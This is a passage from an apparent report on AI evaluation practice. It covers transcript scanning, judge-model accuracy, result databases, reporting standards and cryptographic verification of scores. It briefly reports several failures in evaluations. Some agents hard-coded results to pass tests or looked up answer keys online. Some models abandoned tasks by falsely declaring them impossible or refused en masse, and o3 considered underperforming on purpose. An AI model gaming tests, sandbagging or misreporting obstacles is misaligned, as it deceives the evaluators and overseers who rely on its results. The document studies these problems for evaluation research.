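A scanner is any automatic method for finding a pattern in logs. The simplest kind searches for keywords, but in the example this missed many refusals because models phrased them differently. A language model can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it also makes mistakes. Some scanners continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, until the researchers marked more clearly where the transcript began and ended. Scanners also sometimes report things that aren't there, so Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the scanner to give an explanation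 before the label and to quote the passage that supports it. Inspect Scout numbers the messages so that the model can cite them (Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* gives the details).

Researchers often return to an earlier step after validation. In the example, validation showed that some models had abandoned a task after claiming it was unsolvable. The researchers added this behaviour to their definition of an indirect refusal and reran the scanner. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing the final version on transcripts not used to refine it, for the same reason that evaluators set some tasks aside when tuning prompts.

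The preparation step can hide problems. Removing incomplete runs is reasonable when counting refusals, but it would remove the evidence in a study of crashes. A report should state how many runs the team removed and why.

### What two large reviews found

In 2025, UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models built by two developers. Each model had made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The institute wanted to know whether such figures reflected what the models could do.

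About 30% of the transcripts for one model, B4, ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't judge B4's ability on tasks the model had not tried. A warning that the request violated the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of the transcripts for B5, one of the two best models, so its result of 55% may be too low.

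Three other models tended to stop working and write long messages asking for help or declaring the task impossible. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. Two models set to high reasoning effort used hardly any reasoning tokens. The institute couldn't tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems.

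Kapoor and colleagues inspected 2,184 transcripts from four of the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent had found the official answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. On τ-Bench Airline, the benchmark's own scaffold gave worked examples from the test to the agents. The team discovered this after spending $1,000 on runs with that scaffold, and discarded the results.

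They also compared how often certain problems occurred in failed and successful attempts. An attempt counted as successful if it earned any credit on AssistantBench, solved at least one subtask on SciCode, or solved the task on CORE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Blocked by the environment: failed / successful | Error in using a tool: failed / successful |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% / 2% | 32% / 25% |
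| SciCode | 44% / 28% | 98% / 100% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% / 11% | 90% / 84% |

Tool errors appeared in 98% of the failed SciCode attempts and in every successful one, so someone who read only the failures might mistakenly blame the errors. Problems with the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing package, are a more plausible cause. On AssistantBench, however, the contrast between failed and successful attempts is partly a result of the scanner's rule, which counted an attempt as blocked only if the agent gave no final answer. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent might have failed for another reason even if it had got past the obstacle. Finding out would require restoring the attempt at that point, fixing the problem and letting the agent continue.

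### Records of judging models

When a language model acts as scorer or scanner, its verdicts depend on its version, prompt and settings, just as the tested model's answers do. The institute's case study sets a good example by reporting the exact judge (GPT-4.1, version of 14 April 2025), the temperature and the full prompt. It also explains that the judge read one message at a time because this worked better than reading whole transcripts. The log should also include what the judge received and wrote for each item, since the judge will eventually be retired too.

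Details about an automated grader are easy to omit or misreport. OpenEval's sample entry includes the judge's checklist but identifies the judge only as "gpt-4o", with no version date. Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal scanner labeled 99.0% of 400 transcripts correctly, but they name GPT-5 as the scanner and then attribute the result to Claude Sonnet 4. They later changed the definition of a refusal without reporting a new figure, so the 99.0% applies to a version they no longer use.

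To measure a judge against people, evaluators compare their labels on the same items. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people confirm, and recall is the share of people's flags that the judge finds. Plain agreement can mislead when a behaviour is rare, since a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time if only 5% of transcripts show the behaviour. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

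$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labelled at random at their usual rates. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that never flags anything. The table compares three reviews of the 50 airline tasks with Kirgis and colleagues' own review, which flagged 25. The kappas follow from their counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Kappa |
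|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team at Amazon | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 72% | 0.44 |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. That suits a first pass that people then check, but a team that removed every task GPT-5 flagged would lose 12 tasks that its reviewers considered sound. Using two models as judges didn't solve the problem, because on at least six tasks both raised a flag that the human reviewers rejected.

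The human labels are uncertain too, as the disagreement between the two teams shows. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after the models had flagged some of them, which may have inflated the models' measured recall. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label transcripts without seeing the scanner's output.

Many teams measure only precision, because finding the cases a judge missed requires reading long transcripts it didn't flag. Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts on each of three benchmarks and found precision of 0.87, 0.94 and 1.00. Even the perfect result, 31 out of 31, is compatible with a true precision of about 0.91, and none of the three figures measures how many cases the judge missed.

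Judges can also favour their own answers. Nag and colleagues disclose that their only judge was one of the five models they ranked. Rescoring the same saved records with a judge from another developer would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

### Size, secrets and missing reasoning

Agent logs grow quickly because the scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If each of $k$ turns adds $m$ characters and the log stores every request in full, it holds

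$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{m\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

characters. With 200 turns of 2,000 characters, that is 40 million, although the conversation itself has only 400,000. UK AISI reports that storing repeated messages once, together with better compression, made typical agent logs about ten times smaller. Some still take up several gigabytes.

Analysing transcripts also costs money. In its case study, the institute paid about £30 to check 90 failed attempts for one statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100 per statement, or less if the transcripts of successful attempts are shorter.

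A complete log may be unsafe to publish. A transcript of a successful hack contains working instructions, and a log of real conversations can contain personal information. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing names and giving independent evaluators controlled access. A redacted copy no longer matches the original's fingerprint, so the team should keep the original and record a fingerprint for each version. Logs can also put recipients' computers at risk, because resuming a run in Inspect executes code specified in the log. UK AISI warns users to do this only with logs they trust.

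Logs usually include the questions and often the reference answers, so if they are published, later agents can find them online and later models can be trained on them. A benchmark's owners can publish the logs of a few tasks they are willing to retire, but outsiders then have to trust the owners' results on the rest.

Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning or a count of the tokens used, so the reasoning itself may be missing from the log. This can hide the most important evidence. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose and then answered honestly. Without the reasoning, the log would contain only the honest answer. Evaluators should record whether the reasoning in a log is complete, summarised or absent, and whether the scanner read it. The institute's scanner in 2025 did not read the reasoning, so its low counts for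 some models apply only to what those models wrote openly.

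## Reporting results so that they can be compared

Someone choosing between two models usually looks at a leaderboard or a company's announcement rather than an evaluation log. There, a result often consists of a model's name, a benchmark's name and a score. A fair comparison needs more information, in the same form for every result. Batzner and colleagues created Every Eval Ever to provide it. The project has a schema, which is a fixed list of fields with rules for filling them in, and a public database of results in that form. It launched in February 2026, and by May contributors had added about 230,000 results from 31 formats.

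### What a record contains

Each record describes one run of one model, and its fields fall into five blocks.

| Block | What readers can learn from it | Typical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who tested the model, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard | Organisation; its relationship to the model's developer |
| Model | Which model the evaluators tested and how they reached it | Developer and model name; hosting platform, or inference engine for a local run |
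| Configuration | How the model produced its answers | Temperature, token limit, tools, sandbox |
| Results | What the score means | Dataset, metric, range, margin of error |
| Item-level data (optional) | What happened on each question | Prompt, output, correct answer, score, tool calls |

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, follow a real record through the database. This is a shortened version:

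```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_organization_name": "Writer, Inc.",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "wasp", "version": "0.3.0" },
  "model_info": { "id": "moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking" },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "GPQA Diamond",
    "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-04-18T08:11:09Z",
    "source_data": { "hf_repo": "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond" },
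    "metric_config": { "metric_id": "accuracy", "lower_is_better": false },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.8434 }
  }]
}
```

The software company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model it didn't develop, on GPQA Diamond using its own harness, wasp. The score corresponds to correct answers on 167 of the benchmark's 198 questions. The `lower_is_better` field matters when software ranks results automatically, because 0.31 is a poor score on a coding test but a good one on a measure of toxic output. The `hf_repo` field shows where Writer got the questions. The database's description of GPQA lists a different repository, so anyone repeating the test should check that both hold the same questions.

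The example leaves out the configuration block, which comes under `generation_config`. Item-level data goes into a companion file with one line per question.

### Why incomplete and conflicting records stay in

A valid record must list the source, the harness, the model and at least one result with its dataset, metric and score. The generation settings and test date are optional. Even a required entry can be "unknown". For example, a record of GPT-4o's results on Stanford's HELM lists the harness version as "unknown".

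Batzner and colleagues chose loose rules because strict ones would have excluded most existing results. They averaged how often contributors could fill in each field, giving each of the 31 formats equal weight:

| Field | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the data | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Sample size for the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
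| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |

Requiring every record to include the temperature would have excluded most of these results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost about $370,000 with an expensive model and a second model as judge, even if every test were a short question set. Some results could not be rerun because the tested models are no longer available. When a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves the field out instead of entering a default, so that nobody mistakes a missing temperature for a temperature of zero.

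The share of results that name a hosting platform depends heavily on the method of averaging. It is 27% if every format counts equally, but less than 2% if every result does. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading research papers, and almost none of those name a platform. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that providers named the platform 2% of the time and the temperature less than 25% of the time, but the first figure counts results equally and the second counts formats equally. If both figures count formats equally, the platform is reported more often than the temperature.

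Conflicting results also stay in the database. Each run gets a random identification number, rather than one computed from its model, benchmark and settings. With computed numbers, two runs that differ only in something nobody recorded would get the same number and be merged. Both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B are therefore valid records, and the harness field shows the difference between the runs. The software that checks submissions warns about likely duplicates but accepts them.

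Nobody can edit a record after the project accepts it, because someone may already have used it in an analysis. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. If developers objected that a leaderboard had tested their agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite a new one, without ruling on which run was right. No such dispute had arisen when Batzner and colleagues wrote these rules, so the procedure was untested.

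These choices leave more work for whoever analyses the data. In the project's list of the most-tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Counted as one model, they would be second, three runs ahead of GPT-4.

Contributors can also send their results to Community Evals, a system that Hugging Face launched in the same month to display scores on its model pages. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the research group behind the database, explains how this works. Hugging Face requires only the dataset, the task and the score. A badge on each score shows whether the model's author or someone else submitted it, and the score can link to the full record. Anyone may submit a score for any model. The model's author can reject or hide the score on Hugging Face, where people download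 the model, but can't remove the result from Every Eval Ever.

### One loss, two perplexities

Even with complete generation settings, two results can't be compared if they report different metrics under the same name. Batzner and colleagues found this problem with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Researchers often use it to check how much worse a model gets when it is compressed to make it smaller and cheaper to run.

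The calculation starts with the loss $L$, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the text's actual tokens. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers divide $L$ by the length, which they can count in tokens or in words:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{token}} = e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}} \qquad \text{PPL}_{\text{word}} = e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$$

The script that came with GPTQ, a popular compression method, divides by tokens. EleutherAI's harness reports perplexity per word and per byte instead. On the WikiText benchmark, the same loss gives these results:

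| Model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.4687 | 8.7939 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.8605 | 12.2907 |

Suppose a researcher compresses Llama-2-7B and measures a perplexity of 5.60 per token. The original model's per-token perplexity is 5.47, and lower is better, so the compressed model is slightly worse. If the researcher instead compared 5.60 with a published figure of 8.79 for the original model, compression would seem to have greatly improved it.

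The choice also changes the comparison between the two models. Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. The logarithms of the figures imply that Llama's tokenizer produces about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT's about 1.05. Dividing the total loss by more tokens lowers Llama's average loss per token. Per-word perplexity is therefore the better basis for comparing models that split text differently. Every Eval Ever records the variants under separate names, so software that groups results by metric won't mix them.

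### From a benchmark's name to a full path

Evaluation Cards, which Ghosh and colleagues released in June 2026, combine Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and display the result on a website. They replace the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels. For the statement that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the path is:

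| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that reports several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the dataset | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path also helps to separate combined results. HELM's record for GPT-4o contains a mean of 63.4% and scores on five benchmarks, including 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The software groups the MMLU-Pro score with other organisations' results on that benchmark and marks the mean as a summary, so that nobody counts it as a sixth benchmark.

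A path identifies what the evaluators measured, but not how they ran the model. Three organisations report results for GPT-5 on MATH-500, and the scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%. To help readers judge such differences, Ghosh and colleagues compute four signals:

- **Reproducibility** is a warning that a result lacks the temperature or the token limit. For agents, the result also needs the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
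- **Completeness** is the share of 28 fields that someone has filled in for a benchmark, including its goals, scoring and known limitations. A field with several parts can earn a fraction.
- **Provenance** shows whether the developer, an outside party or both reported the result, along with the risks associated with the benchmark.
- **Comparability** is a warning that scores for the same model, benchmark and metric are too far apart.

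The comparability warning appears if

$$\frac{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}} > 0.05$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest reported scores, and $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the ends of the metric's scale. For a percentage, the limit is 5 points. The software makes this comparison between different setups from one reporter and between different reporters.

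The website lists the missing fields by name for researchers and gives policymakers a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody documented how the model was prompted. It gives no grades. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains that an empty field counts as a claim nobody made, not as an error.

### What the signals found

Ghosh and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. (The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews with practitioners, while the main text gives 101,955 and 12. The differences are too small to matter here.)

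| Finding | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks at least one minimal reproducibility field | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Average share of the basic fields filled in | Developers 0.0%, third parties 16.6% | 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both reported |
| Completeness of the benchmark's documentation | 10.7% (median) | 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
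| Scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |

The reproducibility test is easy to pass in principle, since it requires reporting only two settings for a plain question set. A result can pass without reporting the seed or the hardware. But the test can be too strict for the newest closed models. Evaluators often can't set these models' temperature, so an empty field may mean there was nothing to report. A value such as "not adjustable" would distinguish these cases from real omissions.

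The comparison between developers and third parties is fairer than most because it covers the same models and benchmarks. But it includes only what people entered in the database. If a developer reported the temperature in an appendix and a volunteer copied only the score, the temperature field is empty. A figure of exactly 0.0% could result from how people collected developers' results as well as from what developers left out.

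The completeness figure depends even more on the project's own coverage. A score of 10.7% means 3 fields out of 28 are filled in. Many of the fields come from benchmark descriptions that a language model writes from papers and repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with a description score 93% and the others 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because two thirds of benchmarks have no generated description, and a benchmark without one can score 11% even if its paper is excellent.

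The last row of the table needs the most care, because the paper also gives a much lower figure. Only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter have scores that differ by more than the limit. Ghosh and colleagues call the two figures equivalent, but they measure different things. Scores differed in about half of the pairs that the software could compare, but in most of the 900 pairs it most likely had nothing to compare, because the parties didn't report the same metric.

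The fixed limit also doesn't account for sampling error, so it is too strict for small tests and too lenient for large ones. In the earlier Terminal-Bench example, two single runs with identical setups would trigger the warning about 31% of the time. Setting a better limit requires the numbers of questions and attempts, which many records lack.

Some of the differences may come from matching the wrong results. Ghosh and colleagues checked samples of 200 model names, 200 benchmark names and 200 metric names. Their software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, but only 77.4% of the benchmarks and 86.7% of the metrics. In their most striking example of disagreement, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

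The finding that few results have a second reporter is more robust. Even if poor matching had hidden half of the overlaps, more than 96% of the pairs would still have only one reporter. The finding covers only the results that people collected, which lean towards English-language tests and leading models. An unknown number of second reports may exist elsewhere.

### Who has to disclose what

A database can collect only what someone has published, so other proposals aim to change what evaluators publish. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite its name, asks developers to put a short card wherever people can get the model. The card lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested. For each benchmark, it gives the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the metric, and the score with a plain prompt and no worked examples. Results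 with other prompt styles are optional.

Dhar and colleagues kept the card short because, they argue, developers neglect longer forms that take too much time, and most readers can't use them. In their sample card for the open model OLMo 2, only three of the nine capability results include the plain-prompt score that is meant to make models comparable. The short format makes this gap easy to see, but readers still have no common basis for comparing the other six results. The card also has no fields for the harness, the number of runs or the margin of error.

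STREAM is much more demanding but covers a narrower area. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is for developers' reports on testing a new model for abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for partial credit and a longer list for full credit. Developers should give an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement.

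*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of why such details matter. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling, which hid the newer model's progress on a dangerous ability. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but readers needed to know about the harder one to see that equal scores might not mean equal ability.

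*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of a test than on its settings. It asks anyone who reports an audit, including developers who test their own models, to cover six topics: who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also asks auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

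Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, with 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and lowest on access (0.35) and how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). None of the seven reports by outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and AISI) scored a point for selection and payment. The scores measure how fully reports disclose this information, not the quality of the work, so a report that says nobody reviewed it and explains why gets full marks for review.

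Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, was written for the NAAIMES network of government institutes but applies to every kind of evaluator. It sets out five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. It also lists what evaluators should withhold from the public, such as dangerous test material, working attacks and a large part of any test set that developers might train on.

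| Proposal | Who should report | What they should disclose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Developers, at release | Languages, abilities, metrics and prompt styles | Harness, number of runs, margin of error |
| STREAM | Developers, on chemical and biological benchmarks | 28 detailed criteria, from example questions to what would change the conclusion | Other risks and ordinary capability tests |
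| Audit Cards | Anyone who reports an audit | Auditors' identity, access, selection, payment and review | Technical details, which depend on the type of test |
| Canadian guidance | All evaluators | Purpose, method, settings, limits and conflicts of interest | Exact fields, so readers can't easily count what is missing |

EvalCards, with a few more fields, would best suit someone comparing many models, because small developers are most likely to complete a short form. Someone deciding whether to believe a company's claim that its model is safe needs STREAM's detail and the information about access and payment that Staufer and colleagues ask for. A complete list of settings doesn't show whether an evaluator had only two days with the model or depended on its developer for money.

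### Whether reporting rules change what developers do

All four proposals are voluntary, and there is little direct evidence that they work. In IBM Research's article, Batzner predicts that reporting practices will shift once the community sets a new standard. Ghosh and colleagues are less hopeful about forms filled in by hand, since earlier ones never became widespread, so they extract information automatically.

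The growth of Every Eval Ever doesn't show that developers have changed either. Contributors converted most of its results from papers and leaderboards, which takes no effort from the developers. As of May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list of organisations that had supplied results, and Google DeepMind accounted for only 108 of about 230,000 results.

STREAM makes it possible to test reports properly. Reed and colleagues applied it to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard, and asked the companies' safety teams to check the findings. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but no single evaluation came close to meeting that many.

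| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, for one evaluation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria, which include giving an example question and fully describing how the evaluators tried to get the best performance from the model. These scores are a baseline for the same companies' later reports. If those reports, scored in the same way, improved on the items that STREAM highlights but not on others, that would be good evidence that the standard had an effect.

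Some evidence suggests that legal duties have more influence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, found that five large developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the deadlines mattered, though the companies may have had other reasons. A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risks, so a better one doesn't necessarily come with better evaluation reports. The index also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

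Laws that require reports also leave open what a good report contains. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, offers a common standard intended to satisfy all three. Regulators who want comparable evaluation results would need a similar standard for reporting test settings and scores.

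Mandatory checklists also have risks. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a company meets its obligations by disclosing incomplete or flattering information. The Canadian guidance warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming. Detailed lists can also become outdated. For example, a rule that every report must state the temperature would already be outdated for some models. Voluntary reporting avoids some of these problems, but it lets developers omit unflattering details without consequence.

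The two approaches suit different purposes. A public archive should accept partial records, because an old score with missing details is still useful and a strict rule would mostly exclude results that nobody can repeat. When a developer cites an evaluation as evidence that a model is safe to release, a short mandatory list is reasonable, because the developer ran the test and has the information. The list should accept "unknown", "not adjustable" and "withheld" as answers, with a reason for each. A developer can then comply without inventing an answer or publishing something dangerous, and readers can see which facts the developer withheld.

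## Letting outsiders verify results when the model or test is secret

Developers and evaluators often have good reasons to keep tests and models secret. Language models learn from text collected online, so a model may have memorised a benchmark's questions and answers if they were on the web before its training. This problem, called contamination, raises scores without making models more capable. Publishing tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can help people who want to do harm. Companies guard the weights of their best models because a thief could run the models freely and remove their safeguards. But outsiders who can see neither the test nor the model have to trust the reported score.

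Most evaluations can release more than they do, because different materials carry different risks:

| Material | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, settings, scoring rule | Everyone, before the run | They don't reveal the answers |
| A random sample of harmless tasks | Everyone, at any time | Readers can see what the test is like |
| The other harmless tasks, with transcripts | Everyone, after the test is retired | Anyone can then replay the old results |
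| Hazardous tasks and working attacks | Auditors only | Auditors need them to judge the result, but others could misuse them |
| Weights | Nobody outside the company | Auditors can work through a controlled interface |

### What the provider sees of a private test

A third party can write a test, keep it secret from every developer and run it on all their models. Developers then can't pick flattering questions or train on the answer key. But if a model runs on its developer's servers, the third party has to send every question there. In an agent test, the developer also receives each file and tool output that the scaffold passes to the model. The developer doesn't get the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model may be able to work out the answers.

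A private test is most secret the first time an evaluator uses it on a company's models, because the company could then keep the questions or train on them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator usually can't check that the company complies. Evaluators can limit the damage by holding some tasks back for later models.

A public sample lets readers judge the quality of the questions and can reveal contamination. Suppose evaluators publish 50 of 500 tasks, chosen at random, and a later model solves 80% of the public tasks but 60% of the hidden ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 14 points, so the 20-point gap means the model has probably seen the public answers. Publishing 200 tasks would lower that threshold to about 9 points but leave only 300 hidden. The comparison can't detect a leak of the whole test, because that would raise both scores.

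### Publishing a hash before the run

Evaluators can prove that they didn't change a secret test after seeing the scores. Before the run, they put the tasks, answer key, scoring code and plan in one file, compute its hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents), and publish the hash somewhere they can't edit. An auditor who later receives the file computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

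The file also needs a long random string, or outsiders could guess short contents. An answer key for ten four-option questions has only $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible versions, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds to find the match.

With a single hash of the whole file, evaluators must reveal all of it or nothing. To reveal tasks one at a time, they can build a Merkle tree by hashing each task separately, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until one hash remains. With 1,000 tasks, the tree has ten levels, so evaluators can prove that a task was in the test by publishing it with ten hashes from the tree. If a public lottery held after the commitment decides which tasks they reveal, they can't pick the best ones as their sample.

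Committing to a test with a hash takes almost no computation, however large the model is, because the method doesn't involve the model. For the same reason, it proves little about the run. Auditors still have to trust that the evaluators used the committed file and didn't commit to ten different tests, then reveal only the one with the most flattering results. A hash also doesn't keep a test out of training data.

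South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, point out that a company could commit to a private benchmark in this way and show its models improving on it without releasing the questions. They add that such results carry no information on their own. A score of 70% on an unseen test means little without another model's score to compare it with.

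Evaluators can extend the idea from the test to everything used in the run with an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's parts. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that includes hashes of the model file, the container and the outputs, along with the batch size, numerical precision and chip type. The researchers tested it on a cancer-prediction model in a simulated research environment and report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity", a measure of how closely a second run matched the first byte for byte. That model was a set of decision trees, which is far easier to repeat exactly than a language model on a busy server. For a closed model, the evaluator also can't compute the hash of the weights and has to trust the one the developer supplies.

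### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts its memory and keeps out even the owner of the machine. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to evaluate a secret model on a secret test:

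1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor the test, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave computes hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. It runs the test and produces one overall score.
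4. The chip signs a second statement that links the score to those hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights. If the hardware worked as promised, the signed statement proves which code ran which test on which model, and what score it produced.

Everyone involved therefore has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken such enclaves, for example by deducing secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Repeating the test on several vendors' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also make the secrets less safe, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak them.

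Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per number, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor, so it was slow:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

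The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics processor, but that ratio compares two set-ups without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about 5 times with graphics processors that support attestation, but they didn't test this. They note that this technology didn't yet work across several graphics processors, which the largest models need.

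Publishing only one overall score also makes scoring errors harder for outsiders to find. An enclave would still have signed HAL's faulty airline scores, and outsiders would have had no transcripts to check. The auditor should therefore let independent reviewers read the test code and check the scorer on an open model, where everyone can see the transcripts.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

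A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. South and colleagues applied this to evaluations with zkSNARKs, which are proofs short enough for anyone to check quickly. They first convert a model into a long list of equations that hold only if every step of its calculation is correct. The developer commits to the weights $W$ by publishing their hash $H(W)$. For each question $x_i$, it then publishes

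$$\big(x_i,\; f(x_i, W),\; \pi_i,\; H(W)\big)$$

where $f(x_i, W)$ is the model's answer and $\pi_i$ is a proof that weights with this hash produce that answer. Anyone can check the proofs and compute the score. The developer can also add a proof of the scoring step and keep the individual answers private.

Outsiders have to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the developer or a chip maker. South and colleagues' system also relies on random numbers that many volunteers created together, and it is secure as long as at least one volunteer destroyed their share.

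At first, the method worked only for tiny models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token and a 219-gigabyte key to make the proof. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take a month on one machine. Later systems are far faster:

| System | Largest language model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
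|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 6.5 minutes for one inference with a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41–50 times as long as computing them | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 70–95 times as long as ordinary processing | Yes |

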